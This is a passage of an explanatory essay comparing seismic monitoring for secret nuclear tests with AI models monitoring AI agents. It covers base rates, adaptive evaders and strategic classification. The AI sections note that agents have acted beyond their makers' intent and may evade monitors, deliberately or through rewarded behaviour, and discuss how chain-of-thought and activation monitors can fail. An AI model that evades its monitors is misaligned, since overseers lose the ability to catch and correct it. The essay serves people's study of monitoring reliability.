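# How reliable learned detectors are against evaders who adapt: seismic test-ban monitoring and AI monitors

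## Detectors, evaders and the two monitoring problems

A monitor is a person, an instrument network or a program that watches some party for forbidden acts. Since the late 1950s, seismologists have worked on monitoring the ground for secret underground nuclear tests. More recently, AI companies have begun to use AI models to monitor other AI models, because they cannot be sure how the systems they build will behave. Both kinds of monitor rely on learned detectors, whose decision rules are fitted to labelled examples instead of written by hand. Both may also face an adaptive evader, a monitored party that changes its behaviour in response to the detector. A detector that does well on its examples can do badly against such a party. Seismologists have long disagreed about how badly, and AI researchers have more recently begun to debate the same question.

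### From a score to an alarm

A learned detector usually gives each event a numerical score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. The inputs might be the strengths of several kinds of wave for a seismic event, or the commands an AI system has just issued. The builders fit the scoring rule on ground truth, meaning cases whose real nature they know independently of the detector, so that forbidden acts tend to score high and innocent events low.

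A rule can also come straight from theory. In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an earthquake from an explosion was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how this rule failed in practice because background noise often hides the first movement. The methods that replaced it came from comparing recordings of known earthquakes with recordings of known explosions and looking for differences. A learned detector does mostly the same thing, but it uses more inputs and a computer does the fitting instead of a person.

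The scores of forbidden acts and innocent events almost always overlap, so the detector makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of forbidden acts that it passes as innocent, and its false alarm rate is the share of innocent events that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, and lowering the threshold does the opposite. To reduce both, the monitor needs a score that better separates the two groups.

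Miss rates are hard to measure because a missed act leaves no entry in the monitor's records. Occasionally, other records later reveal what was missed. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) counts 340 underground tests at the Soviet site of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from far away. When archives from Central Asian stations opened after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 explosions that nobody in the West had recognised, most of them small. That is a miss rate of 7 or 8 percent for tests whose signals nobody had tried to fake.

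### One hidden test among 7,500 earthquakes

An alarm's value depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is how common forbidden acts are among everything the detector examines. Richards and Zavales estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year. Suppose that one hidden nuclear test also takes place in a year, and that a detector has a false alarm rate of 1 percent and a 90 percent chance of flagging a nuclear test.

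The detector then flags about 75 earthquakes (1 percent of 7,500) and, on average, 0.9 of a test. The chance that any given alarm is the test is

0.9 / (0.9 + 75) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 percent.

Earthquakes outnumber tests by thousands to one, so even a detector that correctly identifies 99 percent of earthquakes and 90 percent of tests produces alarms that are almost all false.

The monitor can try to fix this by changing the threshold. For illustration, the table assumes that scores for earthquakes and nuclear tests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for earthquakes and 3.6 for tests. The row for a threshold of 2.33 shows the example above.

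| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 270 | 0.4% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10% | 75 | 1.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.135% | 27% | 10 | 7% |
| 3.6 | 0.016% | 50% | 1 | 30% |

By the time an alarm has a 30 percent chance of being real, the detector is missing half of all tests.

The example is generous in assuming a hidden test every year. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), the world's monitoring network has detected fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996. If a hidden test occurred once in ten years, the average alarm would have about a 0.12 percent chance of being one. The problem is worse for smaller events. The National Academy of Sciences puts the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more at about 60,000 a year, and at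 that level the same detector would raise 600 false alarms a year.

In another respect the example is too harsh, because seismologists rule out most earthquakes before applying a detector to the rest. Richards and Zavales cite a 1983 study in which 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more were plainly earthquakes, because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. If the same held at magnitude 4, and the detector still flagged 1 percent of the remaining earthquakes, false alarms would fall from 75 to 7 or 8, and the chance that an alarm was the test would rise to about 11 percent. Reliable, easily obtained facts about where an event happened can improve monitoring more than a good deal of work on the detector's score.

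Estimates of the number of earthquakes have also mattered politically. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, well over twice the modern figure. With that many earthquakes, the detector in the example would produce 200 false alarms instead of 75, and a test ban would look harder to police.

### When the watched party responds

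Everything in the table depends on the assumption that next year's events will come from the same two bell curves as last year's. If they do, an error rate measured honestly last year is a good forecast. Natural earthquakes come fairly close to meeting this assumption, because faults don't change in response to what seismologists publish.

Often, though, conditions drift. New mines open and their blasts appear in the records. Instruments also age. Speakers at a 2025 conference that the Seismological Society of America reported on warned that seismometers need regular recalibration after installation, and that seawater corrodes underwater microphones. AI developers replace one model with another that writes and acts a little differently. Drift can damage a detector badly, but because nobody directs it, it may increase false alarms as easily as misses. The well-understood remedy is to collect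 new labelled cases, recalibrate and fit the rule again.

A party that responds to the detector poses a different problem, because it raises only the miss rate. Suppose that in the illustration above an evader shifts its tests so that their scores centre on 2.6 instead of 3.6. At the same threshold, the miss rate rises from 10 percent to 39 percent, while the false alarm rate stays at 1 percent because the earthquakes have not changed. The average number of alarms per year falls only from 75.9 to 75.6, too small a change for a monitor tracking that number to notice. Refitting the detector is also harder, because the monitor never receives labels for the successful evasions.

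A responding party does not always win, however. It has to know or guess what raises the score, and be able to change those things without losing what it wanted from the forbidden act. It may also give up, as the monitor hopes. In a fixed or drifting world, the base rate is a fact about nature. Here it depends partly on whether the party decides to attempt the forbidden act, and the quality of the detector is one factor in that decision.

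### Listening for underground tests

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send waves through the Earth. The fastest are P-waves (primary waves), which squeeze and stretch rock as sound does air. S-waves (secondary waves) travel more slowly and shake the rock at right angles to their path. An explosion pushes outward, which produces especially strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which puts relatively more of the energy into S-waves. Slower waves also travel along the surface. Seismologists tell the two sources apart using measured features called discriminants, most of which compare the strengths of these waves.

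Seismologists express the size of an event as its magnitude, a logarithmic measure in which one unit is a tenfold change in wave amplitude and 0.3 of a unit is about a doubling. The size of a nuclear explosion itself is its yield, the energy released, in tons or kilotons of TNT. A kiloton is now by definition a trillion calories, or 4.2 × 10¹² joules. To get from one to the other, researchers plot explosions of known yield against their magnitudes and fit a line. Richards and Zavales give two such lines, with Y as the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

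- for the Nevada Test Site in the United States, magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y;
- for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

The yield that a given seismic magnitude indicates depends heavily on the rock at the test site. A magnitude of 4.75 means about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan. In 1960, when American negotiators proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, they believed this meant 19 or 20 kilotons. They had extrapolated from a handful of explosions at one site, and their estimate was about eight times too high for Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union would later do most of its testing. The relationship they had learned from those explosions failed on cases outside its examples, even though nobody was trying to evade detection.

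Monitoring has several steps. Detection means noticing that an event happened, and identification means deciding what kind of event it was. When stations picked up two small events in northern Iran in October 2024, that was detection, and the later work that showed they were natural was identification. Between these steps, analysts must work out which of the many wiggles in the day's recordings from different stations belong to the same event, and then where it happened. Rainier, the first fully contained US underground nuclear test, shows why this matching matters. It took place in September 1957 and had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked it up no further than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a recording from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point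 out that the same recording contained numerous wiggles of about the same size over 24 hours, so the one from Rainier would have meant little without other stations to match it against.

Identifying a seismic event generally requires a stronger signal than detecting it. For waves recorded at great distances, the National Academy of Sciences gives a rule of thumb that the difference is half a magnitude unit, or about three times the amplitude. For waves recorded closer in, it sees little or no difference.

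Doubts about identification shaped the first of the three main test-ban treaties. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a complete ban, with data from only one underground nuclear explosion. They agreed on a design for a worldwide network but not on what to do when it recorded an event nobody could identify. The Western side wanted to send inspectors to the site, but the Soviet side feared they would spy. By the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev was offering 2 or 3. American scientists then expected 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75, so the two sides were in effect negotiating how many false alarms to inspect. They never agreed on a number. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.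 Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that the negotiating body in Geneva worked by consensus and failed to reach it, so the treaty went to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. The treaty is still not in force because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it, and nine have not. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) names the United States, Russia and China among the nine, and reports that President Trump has accused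 Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

The treaty organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs most of the planned International Monitoring System. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, counts 307 certified facilities out of an eventual 337. Fifty primary seismic stations are meant to send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones to send it on request. Other stations record low-frequency sound in the air or sound in the oceans, or sample the air for radioactive material. The data centre in Vienna can screen out events that look clearly natural, but under the treaty each member state decides whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

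Floyd says the system can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, some 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. In April 2026 the news outlet Rudaw quoted him as "way less confident" below that level. The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The National Academy of Sciences had expected the finished network to detect explosions as small as 30 to 60 tons across most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the Academy's figure covers only unconcealed explosions packed tightly into hard rock, while Floyd gives one round number for the whole world. He is probably also more cautious because he would have to answer for a miss.

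On the two lines above, a 500-tonne explosion would register at about magnitude 4.2 in Kazakhstan and 3.7 in Nevada. An evader would therefore have to hide a test at the edge of the network's stated capability among roughly the 7,500 earthquakes of the worked example, or among more if the test were in softer rock. An evader who could muffle the explosion by setting it off in a big cavity, which specialists call decoupling, would lower its magnitude further, into the range of small earthquakes and quarry blasts.

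### AI models watching AI models

Companies increasingly deploy AI models as agents, which write and run programs, search the internet and send messages to carry out long tasks by themselves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that no developer can yet promise that an agent will do only what its makers meant it to do, and that in several recent incidents agents did something else. One of these incidents happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body whose researchers wrote the paper.

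The usual remedy is another AI model that reviews what the agent is doing and, if something looks wrong, can block the action before it causes harm or call in a person. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), such monitors look for problems such as plain mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Only some of these involve an evader. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident is not hiding anything, and a detector tuned on accidents may be of little use against an agent that hides what it is doing. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and everyday use, but AISI's primer warns that many of the techniques are new and that people understand their limits poorly.

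A monitor of this sort can read actions, activations and chain of thought, the three inputs listed in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

Actions are what the agent does outside itself, such as running commands and changing files, together with the results that come back. The agent can do direct harm only through its actions, so they are hard for a monitor to ignore. But the same command can serve an innocent purpose or a bad one, and some of the damage may have happened by the time a harmful pattern is clear.

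Chain of thought, or reasoning text, is the working that a model writes out before it acts or answers. If an agent writes that it intends to switch off a safety check, a monitor can detect the plan before the command runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, calls this a unique opportunity, but concedes that the method lets some misbehaviour through and the opportunity may be fragile. The monitor relies on text that the model itself produces, and that text may not reflect the computation that drives the action.

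Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. People cannot read them directly. Researchers record them while a model does things they have already categorized, such as giving honest and dishonest answers, and fit a detector to the difference. Of the three, this method is the most similar to the seismologist's, because it fits a rule to physical traces that the monitored party did not produce for anyone to read.

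In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study drawing on 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues add two sources of evidence: the memory a system keeps, and training that makes it more honest about itself.

Monitorability is the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system when it does something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening.

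Base rates are a problem for AI monitors too. If an AI service's agents take a million actions a day, a monitor with a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Seismologists know fairly well how many earthquakes occur, but it is much less certain how often AI agents do something seriously forbidden, so nobody can say with much confidence how many real violations there would be among those million actions.

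The comparison with test-ban monitoring is useful partly because it is imperfect. Unlike a treaty inspector dealing with a state, an AI developer can run the same model a thousand times on the same task, plant situations where the developer knows the right answer, examine the model's internals, and change its training in response to what it finds. But seismologists can rely on granite to carry waves as it did last year, while next year's model may not resemble this year's in the respects that the detector depends on. The evaders also differ. A state that hides a test does so deliberately, but an AI model might get past its monitor either by planning to or because its training rewarded behaviour that the monitor happens to miss, and both raise the monitor's miss rate.

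### Three views of the contest

People who disagree about how far to trust monitors have tended to take one of three positions. The most pessimistic is that the evader has the advantage, because the evader picks the time, place and method, and the monitor must be ready for any choice. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development and opposed a test ban, compared the contest in 1958 to the one between bootleggers and police, in which "the bootlegger has a great advantage".

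An opposing view holds that evasion usually fails because the evader must succeed at several things at once. The National Academy of Sciences observes that a state planning a secret test has to keep the seismic waves, the radioactive gases and anything a satellite might photograph all below the level of detection. A method that defeats one sensor may not work against the others.

Others think both camps set the wrong standard, and that a monitor only has to make serious cheating too risky to be worthwhile, not catch every violation. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) similarly describes the task as putting potential violators at risk of detection. A risk well short of certainty may be enough if the consequences of being caught are severe and the violations that go undetected are too small to matter.

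These views can all be right about different cases, and which one fits a given case depends largely on things people can measure. In seismology, these include whether an explosion can be made to look like an earthquake and how much of a test's signal a cavity or a nearby mine blast hides. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a system can control what its monitor reads while still doing the forbidden thing. In both fields, it also matters whether a detector's score on its test cases holds for cases it has never seen, and what an alarm or a doubtful event can prove to someone who would prefer not to believe it. The pace of improvement matters too. In 1959, Romney greatly underestimated what seismology would be able to do twelve years later, and it is an open question whether AI monitors will improve faster than the systems they watch.

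## The view that the evader has the advantage

In January 1958, six months before the Geneva experts met and before anyone had designed a network to detect tests, Edward Teller argued in *Foreign Affairs* that evaders would have the advantage. He asked whether it was wise to make "agreements which honesty will respect, but dishonesty can circumvent". Jacobson and Stein (1966) quote the passage in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, their history of the test-ban negotiations. In it, Teller also compares evaders to bootleggers and predicts that "the bootlegger will win". TIME's *Beware the Atomic Bootlegger* reported a more technical argument from the same article, that a test ban would not police itself because a nuclear test is easy to notice only if the tester carries it out in the most obvious way.

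Teller's argument was partly political. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), written with the physicist Albert Latter, he held that the United States could not cheat because too many people would have to join in. He thought that whether the Soviet Union would cheat depended on its ingenuity, its willingness to pay and its honesty, but he claimed a firm opinion only about its ingenuity. He also thought that fast-changing technology is especially hard to police. In a 1960 address, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *The Goal of Peace*, he complained that "we do not even know what the inspectors are to inspect".

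Two groups of scientists had meanwhile reached more hopeful conclusions. In April 1958 a US government panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. That summer the Geneva experts agreed on a worldwide network of at least 160 land stations. The network's British designer expected it to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. According to Richards and Zavales, Teller objected that the Bethe panel had completely ignored deliberate evasion and that the Geneva experts had not discussed it.

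He was roughly half right. One of the panel's two assigned questions was to what extent a monitor could detect evasions, but the government had not published the answer when Jacobson and Stein wrote their history. In Geneva, several American scientists described ways of shielding an explosion or making it hard to identify. Soviet delegates belittled these presentations, and the final report mentions the subject only in passing. Bethe himself read a paper that purported to prove that nobody could muffle an underground explosion.

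### The theory of the big hole

Teller, by then director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whether a clever violator could get past the Geneva network. He wanted something to show the President's Science Advisory Committee when it visited in January 1959. The early ideas were fanciful, and one involved a container that would expand like a lung.

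Shortly before the visit, Latter returned to the subject of Bethe's paper and concluded with pencil and paper that Bethe's calculation did not apply if the cavity was big enough. The pressure on the walls would stay low enough for the rock to spring back instead of deforming permanently, so the waves travelling outward would be much weaker. Latter thought the reduction could be as much as 300-fold. The committee, including Bethe, immediately accepted the theory in general terms.

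The government kept the theory secret until December 1959, partly because publishing it would tell the Soviet Union how to evade the network. Jacobson and Stein think the secrecy damaged the American debate. Opponents of a ban worried more about the cavity than about new seismic data, but they argued from the data in public, so supporters never heard the cavity argument and could not reply to it.

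Late in 1959 Bethe and Latter presented the theory to Soviet scientists at another technical meeting in Geneva. According to Panofsky (2005), in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe to Physics*, the Americans chose Bethe because he was a respected physicist known to favour a ban, and they hoped he could convey the seriousness of the problem without seeming to wreck the negotiations. Bethe had to tell the meeting that his 1958 calculations were "not correct". He later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the talk implied that Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale.

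Bethe and Panofsky remembered the Soviet delegation as stunned. Its head, Yevgeni Fedorov, questioned whether the agenda allowed the subject, and then likened Latter's contribution to the book he had written with Teller. Richards and Zavales describe the Soviets as outraged, because they did not see why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways around it. The Soviet scientists tried theoretical counterarguments, but after some informal meetings they conceded that the theory was valid. They still maintained that nobody had shown it would work in practice, which was a fair objection, since the only experiments under discussion were British ones with small charges of TNT. The Americans had brought to Geneva a specialist who had studied whether anyone could dig such cavities, but the meeting never discussed the question.

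Teller gave a different account in an address that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed. He said the Soviet delegation had no valid counterargument and had only asked why anyone would present facts that did not help to make an agreement. He concluded that "there are no technical methods to police a test ban," by which he meant tests underground and in space, since he accepted that a network could police the atmosphere. Khrushchev partly conceded the point in January 1960, when he told the Supreme Soviet that it might be possible to camouflage some underground explosions, but he added that any state that broke an agreement would cover itself with shame.

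### The case after Teller

Later advocates sometimes argue from principle. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from Livermore, calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can give absolute assurance that very small explosions have not occurred. No technology can give that assurance, but by the same standard every detector with a miss rate above zero is worthless. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate*, objected that opponents of a treaty had been predicting undetectable cheating for 45 years. They did so again when the US Senate debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 and voted it down.

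In papers from 1995 and 2002, which the National Academies discuss at length, Turnbull proposed that a state could use large cavities to hide tests with yields much larger than one kiloton, though he treated the method as impractical above 10 kilotons. Teller had made a much broader claim, that a cavity for 100 kilotons could be inconspicuous and fairly cheap. As precedents, Turnbull cited two nuclear explosions that he claimed the Soviet Union had set off evasively in mines, one on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and one in Ukraine in 1979.

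The Academies' seismologists reject both precedents. The 2.1-kiloton Kola explosion registered at magnitude 4.6 on 47 openly available stations, so nobody had muffled it. The Ukrainian explosion, of about a third of a kiloton, registered at magnitude 3.3 on a Norwegian seismometer array, and the seismologists attribute its weak signal to soft rock. This second rebuttal is less complete, because the analysis they cite dates from 1993, a year after *The New York Times* reported the explosion. It shows that instruments recorded the explosion in 1979, but not that anyone in the West recognised it as nuclear at the time.

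People who build detectors give Turnbull's side some support on the physics. *Analysis of cavity-decoupled chemical explosions* (2002), from NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs the array, says that decoupling has long been acknowledged as the most effective way to evade detection.

### The argument as a sequence of moves

Without the Cold War details, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

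- The monitor commits itself to a detector before the evader acts.
- The evader finds out how the detector works.
- The evader needs only one gap, while the monitor has to cover all of them.
- Therefore, accuracy measured on innocent events, or on violators who were not trying to hide, overstates the protection that the detector gives.

For example, the Geneva network's 90 percent figure was for ordinary explosions. Teller said in his 1960 address that setting off an explosion in a cavity could make it look a hundred times smaller. If he was right, the promise about 5-kiloton tests would have applied to tests muffled this way only if they were 500 kilotons or larger.

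Computer scientists later turned this reasoning into mathematics. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier, which labels messages, and an adversary, who sends the spam. The classifier first learns from examples the adversary has not altered. The adversary knows the resulting rule and changes each spam message to get it through. Every changed feature reduces the adversary's gain, so it chooses the changes that lose it the least, and leaves the message alone if the loss would exceed the gain. The classifier then predicts these changes and adjusts by labeling as spam more of the messages that fall just on the innocent side of the line, where disguised spam would land. In the experiments, this filter did much better against the adversary than one trained in the usual way. The paper gives a method for computing each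 side's best reply to the other, but does not prove that either side must win.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies people who want a favourable decision, such as a place at a university. A player called Jury publishes a rule. Contestant, who has features x, may change them to y before being judged, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. Contestant makes the change if a favourable decision is worth more than c(x, y). Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original features x.

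Their main theorem covers costs of the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

where c₂ depends only on the features Contestant ends up with and c₁ only on the features at the start. For such costs, Jury can learn a rule efficiently from labelled examples, and after Contestant responds, that rule is almost as accurate as the best possible rule. For arbitrary costs, the authors prove that even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general. The theorem does not promise that the best rule is good. If changing one's features costs nothing, every contestant can look like every other, and no rule can separate them.

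### What it costs to pass

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and their natural scores run from 1 to 100, with one person at each score. Only those with natural scores of 60 or more would repay the loan. Getting the loan is worth 10 units to each applicant. Anyone can buy extra points, which do not affect whether they would repay, and will do so if the price is no more than the expected gain.

| Rule | Bad risks who pass | Good risks who fail |
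|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 60, nobody can buy points | 0 | 0 |
| Pass mark 60, a point costs 1 unit | 10 | 0 |
| Pass mark 60, a point costs 5 units | 2 | 0 |
| Pass mark 70, a point costs 1 unit | 0 | 0 |
| Secret pass mark of 60, a point costs 1 unit | 5 | 0 |
| Secret pass mark of 70, a point costs 1 unit | 0 | 5 |

The lender's rule is perfect on natural scores, but once applicants can buy points at 1 unit each, everyone scoring from 50 to 59 buys enough to pass. Moving the pass mark to 70 restores perfect accuracy. A bad risk at 59 would now need 11 points, which cost more than the loan is worth, while good risks in the 60s buy the points they lack. Together they spend 55 units to qualify, though they were good risks before they bought any points.

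This repair works because honest applicants can respond too, which earthquakes cannot do. In the earlier earthquake example, the evader's shift raised the miss rate from 10 to 39 percent. A monitor that expects this shift can bring the miss rate back to 10 percent by lowering its threshold from 2.33 to 1.33. But the earthquakes' scores do not change, so the false alarm rate rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, or from 75 false alarms a year to some 690. The monitor is in a better position where innocent parties can cooperate. For example, a mine operator can announce a large blast in advance, and an AI developer can require its systems to work in ways that are easy to check.

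### How well the premises hold

A treaty can make a detector hard to change. Panofsky recalls that the Soviet side at first treated the 1958 experts' report as the legal basis of the talks and therefore unchangeable. By 1959 the American scientists believed that nobody could add anything new once an agreement was signed. Bethe argued that the scientists now knew more about instruments than the experts had in 1958, and in the next sentence that the network's future operators would know no more than the scientists did. Jacobson and Stein note that these two claims are hard to reconcile logically.

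Monitoring kept improving, even though no one built the 1958 network. Latter himself found one of the more significant improvements in detection during the same Geneva meeting where he presented the cavity theory. The National Academies judged in 2012 that advances over the previous decade had made evasive testing harder still. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows formally that the order of moves depends on how fast each side adapts, so a monitor that updates faster than the evader can in effect move second. Seismologists also keep their recordings, so a tester has to get past later analysts as well as present ones. Stored recordings are less useful to a monitor that acts only after the harm is done.

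The evader's knowledge is also incomplete. The Soviet Union helped to design the Geneva network and would have known it well, but states also watch each other by means they do not disclose. In 1958 Fedorov told the Geneva experts that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the current US test series in the Pacific, and gave the time of each. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off, so they concluded that the Soviet information could not have come from any of the methods under discussion. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships may have been listening to American communications.

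But secrecy can also cause errors. The last two rows of the table assume that applicants think a pass mark of 60 or 70 equally likely. Buying points is then a gamble, and only half as many bad risks get through as with a published mark of 60. But if the secret mark is 70, five good risks decide not to gamble and fail, whereas a published mark of 70 produces no errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error caused by secrecy the price of opacity, and give conditions under which a decision-maker does better by publishing its rule.

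The claim that an evader needs only one gap fits a single sensor better than a whole monitoring system, because other sensors may catch what one misses. There are also fewer evasion methods to guard against than Teller feared. Apart from tests too small to detect, the National Academies thought only decoupling and mine masking (hiding a test's signal among those of industrial blasts) deserved serious discussion.

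Most other schemes cost too much. In the table, raising the price of a point from 1 unit to 5 cuts the number of bad risks who buy acceptance from 10 to 2. Cavities are expensive too. The National Academies estimate that fully muffling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt would require a spherical cavity about 73 metres across and some 900 metres underground. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 the project had spent more than that and construction had not begun, although nobody was trying to keep it secret.

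An evasion can even take more money and manpower than it is worth. Teller's associates had also proposed that the Soviet Union might test in space, perhaps behind the moon, with one rocket to carry the bomb and another to carry the instruments. Panofsky chaired a panel that studied the idea. Its members agreed that such tests were technically feasible, but estimated that they would draw so much money and manpower away from other Soviet military work that American security might benefit. Bethe and Teller both sat on the panel and endorsed its report.

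## The view that evasion fails because too much must go right at once

To hide a nuclear test, a state has to do much more than weaken one signal. The seismologist Lynn Sykes argued this in the 1990s by examining where a muffled test could take place and which countries could carry it out. He judged that even a country with long testing experience was very unlikely to be able to hide a test of a few kilotons or more in hard rock. A country that had never had to keep an underground explosion from leaking would struggle to test secretly in any rock.

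The seismology subcommittee behind the National Academies' 2012 report drew on Sykes's work and extended the argument. A state that wanted to explode 1 to 5 kilotons with little risk of discovery would "have to meet all of the many criteria" on a list. The test would have to escape seismometers, satellites, radioactive-gas sensors and human informants all at once. A weapons programme would usually have to do this several times, and every extra piece of equipment at the site would add to the risk of discovery.

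The National Academy of Sciences had reasoned the same way in 2002. It calculated from seismic detection limits alone that a perfectly muffled test of up to 7 kilotons might pass unnoticed. It called that figure implausible because of the other obstacles, and concluded that nobody could reliably hide a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons. The lower figure is a judgement, and the academy admits that specialists have found it hard to agree on a maximum.

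### Nine groups of obstacles

The subcommittee sorted the evader's problems into nine groups. Four concern the ground: whether the state has access to suitable geology, whether it can secretly make a cavity in salt, whether it can do so in hard rock, and whether the cavity and the surface above it will stay in place. Two concern signals: radioactive gases and seismic waves. Two concern organisation: whether the state controls a remote place where everyone involved keeps quiet, and whether its explosions are big and frequent enough to be useful. The ninth concerns hiding a test among mine blasts.

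Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Large cavities are easiest to make in salt, but most regions with thick salt have hardly any earthquakes, so even a weak signal from one would look suspicious. This reverses the base-rate problem, because an alarm is much stronger evidence where innocent events are rare. An evader could pass off digging and explosions in a mining district as ordinary mining, but seismologists have recorded so many of the regular blasts there that an unusual one stands out. Sykes also counted the cavities that Soviet explosions had left in salt. The eight that could fully muffle a one-kiloton explosion are all in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up.

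Some of these obstacles can stop a test before it happens. The National Academy of Sciences recounts that in 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about apparent South African preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari desert. US intelligence had missed these preparations. The warning, which did not depend on seismometers, led to actions that prevented further work at the site.

### Multiplying the chances

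David Hafemeister, a physicist who had evaluated test-ban monitoring for the State Department and the Senate, put numbers on the argument in the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2008). He listed six tasks:

- keeping the explosion from being bigger than planned;
- hiding the excavated material from satellites;
- hiding changes in the ground surface;
- trapping the radioactive gases and particles;
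- escaping nearby seismic stations;
- keeping the secret from spies and other intelligence.

An evader with a 90 percent chance of success at each task has only about a 50 percent chance of hiding one test and a 15 percent chance of hiding three.

The same calculation works for the subcommittee's nine groups. If the obstacles are independent and the evader overcomes each with probability 0.9, then

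- the chance of one undetected test is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent;
- the chance of five undetected tests is (0.9⁹)⁵ ≈ 0.009, or just under 1 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance of overcoming any of the obstacles. The result is sensitive to that chance. At 0.99 per obstacle, the chance of hiding one test is 91 percent. The result also depends on how the problem is divided up. Hafemeister has six items, while the National Academy of Sciences asked ten questions in 2002, which at 0.9 each would give 35 percent. No single test faces all nine groups of obstacles, either. A state would dig in salt or in hard rock, and need not use a mine at all, which leaves seven obstacles and a 48 percent chance. Finally, the product is the chance that a test both happens and stays secret, so a state that can't afford the digging counts as a failure even though nobody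 has caught it.

The point about repetition is stronger because it doesn't depend on the list. The National Academies calculate that an evader with a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has an 81 percent chance of hiding two and a 73 percent chance of hiding three. The evader can improve these odds by setting off smaller explosions. In parts of Europe, Asia and North Africa where seismic waves travel well, the treaty's main seismic network would have a 90 percent chance of detecting an unmuffled explosion of 90 tons in hard rock, but only a 10 percent chance at 35 tons.

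Some states may need only one test. The National Academies give the examples of a new nuclear state that wants to confirm that its first design works, as the United States did in 1945, and an established one that wants to check a repair to a warhead. The relevant figure for such a state is 39 percent, or whatever the true number is, and it might accept that risk.

### One skilled state facing every obstacle

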